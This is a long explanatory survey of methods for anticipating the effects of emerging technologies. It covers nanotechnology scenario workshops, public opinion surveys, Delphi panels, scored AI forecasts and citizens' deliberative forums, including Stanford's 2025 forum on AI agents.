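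The first set contained six scenes about human enhancement. In one, a brain implant supplied its owner with information during rest. In another, a laboratory screened whole populations by sequencing the DNA in sewage. A third described a prison without bars, where inmates were injected with a drug that a radio signal would activate if they crossed a boundary. Selin acknowledged that building the scenes around products framed the discussion in consumer terms, which might discourage deeper questions about identity or religion.

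Scientists at the university then vetted the scenes. The team asked them whether the technology was possible within current understanding, whether there was a better way to achieve the same function, and what would make the scene more plausible. When a scientist objected that nobody was doing such work, the facilitator asked whether the device would function if researchers overcame one particular obstacle. Participants also suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech ran through a database of publications to find who was working on the components. Finally, the participants worked backward from the product to a dated list of the problems researchers would have to solve.

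Vetting caught errors in the drafts. One draft described a tattoo made of magnetic ink that its wearer could rearrange with small electromagnets. An engineer calculated that the magnets would pull the particles out of the skin instead of moving them sideways, and the team dropped the scene. The engineer then designed a tattoo that a magnet could remove. The brain implant became a network of chips because nobody knew where memory was located in the brain.

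These checks kept readers from dismissing a scene on technical grounds, but they covered only the technology. An engineer can confirm that the prison drug would work but has no special knowledge of how courts, guards or inmates would respond to it. In *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, a commentary on the project, Von Schomberg (2011) argued that good public policy also depends on identifying scientists' implicit definitions of social problems. The prison scene, for example, is based on the assumption that the problem with prisons is their walls.

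Selin's team wanted to gather the missing social knowledge through a website, which opened in May 2008. The team invited social scientists, university alumni, campaign groups, policy specialists and nanotechnology researchers to criticize the scenes and expand them into full scenarios. Science teachers, museum staff and defense analysts soon asked to use the material too.

The team struggled throughout to recruit scientists to vet its scenes. A mass mailing and hand delivery of the scenes both failed, so most of those who vetted the first set already knew the center or had worked on science policy. For a second set, on energy, the team tried online surveys. It invited several hundred scientists and received between one and 26 replies for each scene, according to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2009 to September 30, 2010* (2010). A single reply is weak evidence of what a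 field considers feasible, and the team turned to local researchers where answers were few or inconsistent.

The energy scenes ended with questions for discussion. After reading about household units that make electricity from wastewater, for instance, readers considered what would happen to rural areas if living off the grid became easier. This question about a higher-order effect came from the center's staff. The scenes were most useful in classrooms and at science cafés, which was worthwhile but did not put them in front of anyone designing such a unit.

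### Workshops with research groups

CNS-ASU's scenario workshops were more closely tied to actual decisions because each had a partner with plans to make. In the best-known one, the center worked with a laboratory that was developing a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for biomarkers, molecules that can reveal a disease before symptoms appear. Health policy experts and practitioners also took part. Guston reported that the workshop led the researchers to change the focus of their work.

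Of the results of these scenario exercises, this one comes closest to showing that anticipation changed a decision, which is the kind of evidence needed to support anticipation. But the evidence is thin, because Guston, the center's own director, did not describe what the laboratory gave up or took on. A reader therefore can't judge whether the new focus was better, or whether the group would have moved there anyway as its experiments progressed. The change may have been possible because the participants discussed one device with the people who were building it, while those people still had choices.

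Lay people have also written scenarios about this kind of medicine. *Citizen Scenarios for the Future of Personalized Medicine* (2013) describes a six-month workshop in which 22 Germans, supported by moderators and experts, developed scenarios about a future in which doctors detect the risk of disease before symptoms appear. Six months gives participants time to learn the subject, unlike a comment box on a website. But few people can commit that much time, and no laboratory had planned to use the citizens' conclusions.

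The center's second partner was an energy research group preparing to compete for federal money to turn sunlight into liquid fuel. Organizers interviewed the main researchers and then held a half-day workshop in March 2010, where scientists met historians, sociologists and political scientists. Participants identified water and land use as issues likely to shape how the public saw the technology. They also pointed out that new plants take decades to build and depend on long supply chains, so someone would have to plan the supply of mirrors and engineers well in advance. The workshop didn't change the design of the fuel system, but it led to CNS-ASU and its parent center being invited to add a program on policy and society to the grant proposal.

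In the third workshop, CNS-ASU staff wrote scenarios about the future of anticipatory governance. They came up with slogans such as "Train, baby, train" and planned a winter school for about 20 young researchers a year. The center could easily act on this advice because it controlled its own program.

### Actors who respond to one another

Arie Rip and Haico te Kulve, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, built their scenarios around actors instead of products. In a 2008 chapter on "socio-technical scenarios", they began with the parties already involved in a technology, their interests, and the commitments that had become hard to reverse. The writer lets one party make a move, works out how the others would respond, and continues from there. The scenarios then serve as preparation for workshops where the parties meet.

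Food packaging was one of their subjects. In a simple case, a developer offers a film containing nanoparticles that keeps food fresh for longer. A food company is interested but remembers the consumer revolt against genetically modified crops, so it waits for a regulator to approve the film. The regulator waits for a product to assess. With no orders, the developer sells its material to electronics makers instead. Rip and his colleagues called such a deadlock a waiting game. An engineer would not have found this problem by vetting the film, because the outcome depends on what each party expects of the others.

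This approach suits AI agents, whose interaction effects also depend on how the parties respond to each other. It can include the feedback that a futures wheel leaves out, such as agents responding to the deposits that restaurants introduce. But the writer still decides who acts first. If a large retailer in the packaging story had announced early that it would label the film, the regulator would have had a product to assess and the deadlock might never have formed.

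Nanologue's *The future of nanotechnology*, the product of an 18-month project funded by the European Commission, describes a longer chain of this kind. In each of its three scenarios, a researcher looks back from 2015. In "Disaster recovery", Britain loses patience with slow international negotiations and issues weak voluntary guidelines. Factory workers in Toulouse strike over their health, the negotiations collapse, and in 2012 an explosion near Seoul releases several tonnes of nanoparticles. By 2015 a group of European companies wants stricter rules than the European Union's. Manufacturers still sell an anti-wrinkle cream containing nanoparticles but no longer advertise that it contains them.

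That last detail is the most useful part of the story. Companies might hide an unpopular ingredient even if no explosion occurred, and regulators who rely on product labels could prepare for that immediately.

Policymakers can also use scenarios to test rules. In *Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies*, Read, Kass and colleagues first mapped the ways of governing nanotechnology. These range from binding law, which takes long to develop and is relatively fixed, to standards and codes of conduct, which are easier to update. The researchers then wrote four scenarios around the critical uncertainties and used discussion to assess how well the key elements of governance would perform in each. From this test they identified strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats for Europe, and then made recommendations.

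The restaurant grid shows the appeal of this method for AI agents. One possible rule would require agents to identify themselves when they make a booking. If booking sites admit agents, the rule lets a restaurant limit each diner to one table. If the sites block agents, the rule gives every agent's user a reason to break it. The association can learn this without deciding which future is more likely. However, the stress test covers only four futures, and a rule that works in all of them may fail in another.

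### Scenarios in computing research

Computer scientists took up these methods in large numbers only recently. For *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for work published between January 2015 and January 2025. They kept 59 of 555 records, all papers that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

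The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need or value. Another 12 aimed to help marginalized groups imagine their own technologies, 10 to provoke ethical reflection, and 5 to explore reactions to new devices. Only 10 aimed mainly to anticipate threats. The reviewers also graded how much influence participants had.

| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
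| Consult | Rate or comment on set options | 21 |
| Include | Change options that researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Lead the work and decide its outcome | 5 |
| None | The authors wrote and evaluated the scenarios alone | 3 |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the "consult" level. People who only rate a finished scenario are unlikely to add a stakeholder that its writers overlooked. Lay people wrote the scenarios in all five papers at the "own" level. In one, Indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed which green energy technologies would help them. Barnett and colleagues classified the aims and methods of these studies but did not examine whether any developer later changed a product.

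Lay people can also write scenarios in a survey, which costs far less than a workshop. In a 2024 study, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write about the harm that generative AI might do to the news, and then compared what the three groups expected. A survey of this size collects many starting points, but its participants write alone and never have to answer objections from the other groups.

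*AI 2027*, a story published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, centers on AI agents. It gives dates for their progress from unreliable assistants to systems that do most of a leading company's research. It has two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prepared it partly through about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments and respond to one another's moves, much as actors do in a socio-technical scenario. The story's main actors are AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. It gives far less space to employers, shops and courts, where many higher-order effects of ordinary agents would arise.

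### Likelihood, size and later events

A scenario can reveal a mechanism nobody had considered, such as the waiting game, or a group planners had overlooked, such as diners without bank cards. It can't establish how likely an outcome is or how many people it would affect. Four scenarios are not each 25 percent likely just because there are four of them. If 30 of 119 participants write about the same harm, that indicates how easily the harm comes to mind, perhaps because of news coverage. A deposit might turn away one diner in a thousand or one in ten, and the restaurant association would need booking records or a trial to find out.

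Comparing scenarios with later events is possible but awkward. In 2000, Frank Geels and Wim Smit surveyed failed visions of technology. Selin drew on their work to warn that such visions tend to overestimate how fast technology changes and underestimate how fast society adopts or rejects it. In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team checked its scenario against the events of 2025 and found that its numerical measures had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. The team did the grading itself, and most of the measures covered the performance of AI systems and the finances of AI companies, so the result doesn't show how well the team anticipated responses elsewhere in society.

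The Nanologue team said its scenarios were not predictions, so it counts little against them that the explosion near Seoul in 2012 never happened. A fairer test would list the mechanisms in a set of scenarios, such as companies hiding an unpopular ingredient, and check which of them later occurred anywhere. It should also list important mechanisms that the writers missed, since a long enough set of stories will contain some hits by chance. GESDA's *scenarios and foresight* identifies a need for a better understanding of what makes scenario writing successful. Without such comparisons, organizers have little basis for choosing between a two-day workshop and a six-month one.

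### Language models as scenario writers

Language models can write hundreds of scenarios at little cost. Two of the 59 papers in the computing review used such models. In one, from 2024, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had OpenAI's GPT-4 write stories about harm from generative AI in the news, with and without a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act. People then rated the stories for severity, plausibility and other qualities. It is hard to get human writers to produce pairs of stories that differ in only one condition.

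*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reused the stories to collect policy ideas. Each participant read three stories, each about a different harm. For each story, they named four parties that should act and what each should do. This produced about 480 proposals, which implies some 40 participants. The researchers merged duplicates and removed unsuitable entries, leaving 228 proposals for a second group of lay people to rank.

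The researchers preferred GPT-4's stories to human ones because each dealt with a single harm, whereas human writers tended to combine several. This is useful in a survey, where participants need to know what they are responding to, but it is a drawback for anticipating higher-order effects, which arise when one change interacts with another. A person who writes about losing a newsroom job, moving to a cheaper town and finding no local paper there has described a connection that three separate stories would not show.

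The researchers' own choices caused some of the narrowing. They wanted harms that policy could address, so an expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms, including changes in job roles. They also removed proposals that could not become policy, such as families intervening when a relative becomes addicted to AI content, though they examined these separately. Both steps made sense for a policy study, but they excluded responses by employers and families, which are a main source of higher-order effects.

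In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, writers who could use story ideas from GPT-4 produced short stories that readers judged more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than stories by writers without AI. The experiment used ordinary short stories and a model that is now old, so the result may not carry over to scenarios from current models. Still, a group that asks one model for 200 scenarios should expect many versions of a few ideas. It could check by giving lay writers and several models the same brief, hiding who wrote each scenario, and counting the mechanisms and affected groups that appear in only one set.

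## Surveys and scored forecasts

Researchers have two main ways to get the numbers that scenarios can't supply. They can survey people about what they know and expect, as social scientists did repeatedly for nanotechnology, or ask people for the probability of an event and later compare it with what happened, which has become common for AI.

### How little the public had heard

In August 2006 Peter D. Hart Research Associates telephoned 1,014 American adults for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. About 10 percent had heard a lot about nanotechnology, 20 percent had heard some, and 42 percent had heard nothing, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. When the firm repeated the poll a year later, the share who had heard a lot or some had fallen from 30 to 27 percent. In 2008 almost half of adults had still heard nothing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts'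 *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008).

The small drop in 2007 could be due to chance, since a survey of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of three percentage points. Results differed more between surveys. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Familiarity with nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2008) reports that 54 percent of respondents had heard nothing about nanotechnology in 2006, twelve points above Hart's figure for the same year.

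*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reported a December 2006 online survey in which about 80 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet about 90 percent were willing to say whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Many of them were reacting to a two-sentence definition they had just read. Kahan and Rejeski took the answers as quick emotional responses, which give a planner little evidence of what the same people would later buy, avoid or protest against.

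### What scientists worried about

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compares how 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology researchers answered identically worded questions in mid-2007. The researchers came from a list of about 1,000 who were highly cited. They were more hopeful than the public about the benefits, especially for medicine and the environment. The public worried more about five of the seven risks: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots.

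The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that more than 30 percent of the researchers were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent were concerned about pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public. In earlier disputes, such as the one over nuclear energy, scientists had usually seen less risk than the public.

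A chemist who makes nanoparticles may well know something about their toxicity but has no special knowledge of the labor market, so the researchers' lower concern about jobs offers little reassurance. The finding that 20 percent of scientists worry about pollution also does not mean that pollution has a 20 percent chance of occurring.

The article by Scheufele and colleagues also describes an actual higher-order effect, which none of their questions covered. In November 2006 an environmental group asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles under the pesticide law. The retailers Amazon and Sharper Image responded by deleting every reference to nanotechnology from their descriptions of such products. Nanologue's scenario writers had imagined much the same response from the makers of an anti-wrinkle cream. Most of the public did not notice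 the deletions, so an opinion poll could not have detected them.

### How values shape reactions to new information

People who knew more about nanotechnology also liked it more, and some researchers inferred that support would grow as knowledge spread. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this in an experiment with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, one on benefits such as better medical treatment and one on risks such as harm from inhaled particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where 4 meant the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

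The researchers also measured each person's values. Individualists favor markets and private choice, while communitarians distrust the pursuit of self-interest. Hierarchs defend established authority, and egalitarians object to inequality.

| Group | Average after the definition only | Average after both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
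| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The extra information barely changed the overall average but moved the two groups' views apart. Kahan and colleagues also found that people familiar with nanotechnology worried less about mad cow disease and nuclear power. Their knowledge of nanotechnology is unlikely to explain this. More likely, the same values lead some people both to read about new technologies and to approve of them.

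The shifts were small, 0.16 points each on a scale from 1 to 4, and respondents answered right after reading about 150 words. Kahan and Rejeski nevertheless warned that nanotechnology was poised to become as divisive as nuclear power and genetically modified food, though they did not think this inevitable. Priest, in *No Objections to Nano?*, saw isolated protests but little concerted opposition. The experiment could show how people react to arguments from both sides, but whether a public quarrel starts also depends on campaigners, companies and accidents.

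In a related experiment, Kahan's team told some respondents that nanotechnology could help with dangers such as arsenic in groundwater. Those respondents then saw nanotechnology itself as riskier. Answers to a general question about "AI agents" may depend just as heavily on whether respondents picture a shopping assistant or a police system.

Attitudes can still contribute to higher-order effects, as when towns banned trash compactors because of what people believed about incinerators. But a survey of attitudes measures only the belief, not whether a town council will act on it. Researchers can ask more useful survey questions about agents, because people can report what they have already done. For example, a restaurant owner can say whether agents have canceled reservations and what the restaurant changed as a result.

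### Delphi panels

The Delphi method surveys a panel of experts instead of the general public, and the experts answer anonymously in several rounds. Suppose a panel estimates the share of restaurant bookings that AI agents will make three years from now. The organizer reports the median, 20 percent, along with the reasons given by panelists who said 5 or 60 percent, and asks everyone to reconsider. Anonymity keeps a famous panelist from dominating. The estimates may converge because the experts learned from one another, or because the outliers got tired of defending their answers.

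When a policy question has no correct answer for experts to converge on, researchers use a variant called the Policy Delphi, which maps disagreements and the assumptions behind them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on European AI governance in 2024 (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). Of the 203 experts they invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, and 29 answered at least one.

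In the first round, 86 percent of the panel thought robust global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade were desirable, but only 28 percent thought they were likely. The panel was similarly pessimistic about new forms of citizen participation in the EU. When asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changed, the panel gave the most points to resources for enforcement, with 80 of a possible 90. Updating the rules came second with 71, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, came last with 61. Four-fifths of the panel rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

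Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which may help explain that last result. In a group of 22, each person accounts for almost five percentage points. Ojanen and colleagues departed from the standard method by adding new experts in the second round and by not giving the panel the full first-round results to revise. Their study is therefore closer to two linked surveys, and it can't show whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons.

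The panel ranked social adoption as the lowest priority for EU regulation among five stages of AI's life cycle, although the scores were close. Many higher-order effects arise at that stage. Eighty-one percent of the panel also expected AI to outpace governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. The question did not specify what counts as a gap, so nobody will be able to tell whether they were right.

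### Scoring a forecast

In scored forecasting, the organizer decides beforehand what will count as the event happening, and forecasters then give a probability that it will. The most common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 70 percent chance that a city will require booking agents to identify themselves by a given date. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the city does so and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always gets 0.25.

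Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain it will happen would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

A forecaster's score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Organizers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions.

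### The recent record on AI

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd had been more bullish than most, but expected AI to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion by July.

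The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem. Todd judged that AI seemed to have done so in September 2026, and reported that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance that AI would solve a famous problem by December 2027 at 7 percent, which would give a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86.

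Todd chose and scored the forecasts, some of which were informal remarks. But the errors about AI's capabilities were large and nearly all in the same direction, so a different selection would probably not reverse the conclusion.

AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time. However, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

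In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported similar findings from its own benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

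Some of that benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster with enough resolved questions to test had beaten this price by more than chance would explain. A bot could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market, but few higher-order effects have a prediction market.

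### Why good scores may not carry over

Revenue and benchmark scores are easier to forecast than higher-order effects because they have a published history, a clear unit and somebody who reports the next figure. Metaculus hosts similar questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, that resolve within months. A forecaster can extend the trend, see how far off the forecast was and adjust. Higher-order effects often begin when people stop following a trend, as when employers give up on application letters and go back to referrals. These effects may take years to appear, and nobody routinely counts referrals.

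On the questions in Todd's review that came closest to social effects, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by late 2026, and were right, though such a forecast is easy to get right over a short period. These same forecasters had badly underestimated what AI could do, so forecasters who are accurate about AI's consequences are not necessarily accurate about its capabilities.

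Totals can hide changes in smaller groups. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a log of news that bears on public predictions about AI, listed a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19 percent in fields affected by AI. A forecaster who expected no large effect on total employment could be right even if young people had much more trouble finding work.

The log also covers a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that computers would replace radiologists. By 2026 AI had changed radiologists' work but had not replaced them. The number of radiologists depends on hospitals, patients and insurers as well as on AI's ability to read scans.

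Another prediction in the log, attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is that agents would join the workforce in 2025. It has a date but no threshold for joining, which could be anything from one agent doing one employee's task to millions of agents at work. The log links the prediction to a report that Meta abandoned a plan to reorganize around AI and cut some teams by 60 percent. That report is relevant, but without a threshold it can't settle whether the prediction came true.

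### Turning a claim into a question

"AI agents will ruin restaurant reservations" is just as vague. It could refer to canceled tables, endless phone calls or diners who can no longer get in. An organizer who wanted to score it could pick one step in the chain, the spread of deposits, and ask:

*On June 1, 2028, will at least 40 of these 100 Chicago restaurants require a deposit for an online booking for two on a Friday evening?*

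The organizer would randomly select the 100 restaurants beforehand from those that take online bookings, and publish the list along with the number that currently require deposits. In the rules, the organizer would also name the person who checks the booking pages and explain what happens if a restaurant closes, so that people with different views about agents could agree on the answer.

Restaurants may also demand deposits because people fail to turn up, so a yes would not show that agents were responsible. The organizer could ask the same question separately about restaurants whose booking sites admit agents and those whose sites block them. A larger rise in the first group would be only weak evidence that agents were responsible, because the restaurants with the most trouble may be the first to block them.

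The question also omits diners without bank cards, who might matter most to a city council. Someone would first have to think of them, perhaps in a scenario workshop, and then count them using a survey or booking records. Bots can now forecast hundreds of such questions with little effort, so most of the work is in choosing the questions and collecting the actual outcomes.

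## Public deliberation before a technology is widespread

A poll can show that most people have heard little about a technology, but not what they would want after studying it for a month. To find out, researchers hold deliberative forums, in which selected lay people read about an issue, question experts and then give their judgments. Participants may also think of people whom planners overlook, such as diners without bank cards.

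### Six groups and a month of meetings

In March 2008 CNS-ASU held the first National Citizens' Technology Forum, on using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. The forum was based on the Danish consensus conference, in which the Danish parliament's Board of Technology recruits ordinary citizens, gives them reading and access to experts, helps them agree on recommendations, and passes these on to parliament and the press. Researchers at North Carolina State University adapted this model for the much larger United States by adding online sessions. The six hosts were the University of New Hampshire, Georgia Tech, the University of Wisconsin, the Colorado School of Mines, Arizona State and the University of California, Berkeley (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008).

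The hosts advertised in newspapers and online. According to Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, more than 350 people applied and the organizers chose 89. Four of them missed the first meeting and others left later, so the organizers' final count was 74. The month had four stages:

1. Participants completed a questionnaire and read a 61-page background document. It included several of the NanoFutures scenes, such as the brain implant and the sewage screening.
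2. Each group met for a weekend to discuss the reading and choose which concerns to pursue.
3. All six groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, in which they typed their contributions. In some sessions they questioned experts, including a neuroprosthetics researcher, a philosopher and a specialist in medical regulation.
4. Each group met for a second weekend and wrote a report that all its members could accept. Participants then completed a second questionnaire.

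The participants resembled the country in sex, race and age, but not in education or politics. About 31 percent of them had been to graduate school, compared with 9 percent of Americans, and only 9 percent were Republicans, compared with 27 percent nationally. Given how much values mattered in Kahan's experiment, a panel with more conservatives might have reached different conclusions.

### How opinions changed

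The largest change was that people formed opinions. Participants compared the risks and benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement as follows.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are greater | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits are greater | 23% | 46% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

Among those who had an opinion, the share who saw greater benefits stayed near half, while the share who saw greater risks rose from 13 to 29 percent. Participants also became more selective. Opposition grew from 30 to 51 percent for implants that send information from one brain to another, and from 14 to 36 percent for bionic eyes with a zoom. Support for implants that catch diseases early stayed at 89 percent. The share who were worried rose from 65 to 80 percent, yet 98 percent called themselves hopeful before and after deliberating.

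Participants answered four of six factual questions correctly at the start and more than five at the end. But Cobb found that these scores did not explain people's opinions or how they changed. Critics of deliberation, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, warn that group members may drift toward the majority view. On risks and benefits, only one of the six groups moved further in its original direction, and that shift was small enough to be chance. This counts against a strong herd effect, though groups of 9 to 15 people are too small to rule out a moderate one. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from news or conversations outside the forum.

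### What the groups recommended

The six groups wrote separate reports, but their recommendations overlapped. All six wanted effective regulation and better public information, including more forums of this kind. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, priority for treating disease, and safety monitoring with international standards. Five supported public and private investment. Four raised privacy, the role of health insurers, and a formal place for ethicists in decisions. Three raised military or terrorist uses, environmental damage, and the right to refuse enhancement.

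Several of these concerns are about higher-order effects. A right to refuse an enhancement matters most once employers or schools expect people to have it, so the groups that asked for this right were thinking about people who would never choose to use the technology. An insurer's decision about what to cover is also a higher-order effect, because it is an institution's response to the technology.

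Five groups made recommendations about access, and the organizers may have prompted some of them. Stuart Scott, a participant, told the Foresight Institute in *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology* that the organizers seemed interested in how to allocate things "when not all can afford them." Hamlett and colleagues, however, maintained that participants had significant control over which issues to discuss. The organizers could have tested how much the reading shaped the results by giving half the groups a document that did not mention cost.

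### The online sessions and the demands on participants

Jason Delborne and colleagues, some of whom had helped run the Wisconsin site, were more critical of the online stage than the organizers were. The organizers' own figures support this criticism, since the share of participants who preferred online discussion fell from 18 percent to 3 percent, while the share who preferred meeting in person rose from 33 to 70 percent. In a typed discussion among dozens of people, slow typists fall behind, and a reply may arrive after the conversation has moved on.

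Daniel Kleinman, Delborne and Ashley Anderson pointed out how demanding the forum was for citizens. Participants spent two full weekends, plus 18 hours online, and received $500 if they finished. If each weekend took 14 hours, the payment was about $11 an hour, not counting time spent reading. Someone who works on Saturdays or cares for small children would have found it hard to take part, whatever the payment.

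The organizers replied that online sessions let people thousands of miles apart hear one another's concerns, which a single meeting in one city could not do. A facilitator gave everyone a chance to contribute, and people without internet access at home could use a library. Cobb also cited an earlier, smaller forum in which the internet had not prevented good deliberation. But he conceded that consensus conferences were not obviously better than cheaper ways of informing public opinion.

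Participants who dropped out or skipped the second questionnaire were disproportionately white, wealthy and highly educated, so the burden did not mainly drive out poorer people once they had joined, perhaps because $500 meant more to them. These figures exclude people who never applied because of the time involved.

### No agency had to respond

Recruiters told applicants that the forum would produce recommendations for policymakers. Yet *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later chapter about the event, reports that there was "no formal or direct linkage" between the results and policymakers' decisions. No federal agency is known to have acted on the recommendations, and the 2003 Act did not require any to respond.

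The forum showed that lay people could handle a difficult subject, but it could not show that their advice improved a decision, because no decision-maker was waiting for it. The participants seem to have noticed this. They left more confident of their ability to discuss such issues, but less convinced that their opinions could affect political outcomes. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008* (2008) nevertheless counts the forum as a major achievement, because it was the first national deliberation on any scientific topic in the United States.

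### Familiar stories about an unfamiliar technology

British researchers had studied how people form such opinions. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) describes five discussion groups held in London and Manchester in 2005, including one of professional men and another of mothers of school-age children. Each group met twice for two hours, and members researched nanotechnology on their own between sessions. The moderators showed them three accounts of the technology: as a source of useful breakthroughs, as a way to transcend human limits, and as a danger.

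Most participants began by vaguely thinking nanotechnology was clever. They became enthusiastic about its medical uses, then uneasy about unexpected effects, and finally pessimistic that anyone could regulate it. In the first session, one woman liked the idea of an anti-wrinkle cream with nanoparticles. By the second, after hearing that the health effects were uncertain, she would not have used it even if paid.

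Macnaghten found that people made sense of the new technology through stories they already knew:

- **Kept in the dark:** powerful organizations decide, and the public finds out afterward.
- **Bodily invasion:** something invisible enters the body and does harm.
- **Promethean:** people overreach, and nature takes revenge.
- **Artificialist:** people come to treat living things, including one another, as machines.
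- **False modesty:** scientists pretend that they are doing nothing special.

Participants supported these stories with cases they remembered, such as mad cow disease and genetically modified crops. Few of their concerns were specific to nanotechnology.

Familiar stories can still give a useful warning. In 1996, the same line of research found that British people were deeply ambivalent about genetically modified food, two years before the public revolt against it. Participants said they distrusted regulators and saw no good reason for the technology. The nanotechnology groups were just as pessimistic, but no comparable revolt followed. The discussions could identify grievances that campaigners might take up, but could not predict whether they would. Macnaghten called the link between the early attitudes and the later conflict "complicated and uneven", and put much of the blame on institutions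 that dismissed people's objections as unreasonable.

The story of being kept in the dark fits AI agents well, since a person may deal with an agent without knowing it is one, but the story of bodily invasion has little to do with them. A developer who hears people in a forum say they are being kept in the dark should ask which decision they feel excluded from, because reassurance about safety would not answer their complaint.

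### Stanford's forum on AI agents

The closest counterpart for AI agents was the first Industry-Wide Forum, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in November 2025 with six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest models, were not among the companies.

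The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample answers the same survey before and after deliberating. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups on an AI-assisted online platform and put questions to experts. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofit organizations checked the materials for balance. Unlike the 2008 groups, participants in a Deliberative Poll do not have to agree on a report. This removes the pressure to reach consensus but gives them less opportunity to add recommendations of their own.

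Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if agents protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They preferred agents that adapt to local culture, provided the agents ask users about their norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents should not infer these norms from location or language, and that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

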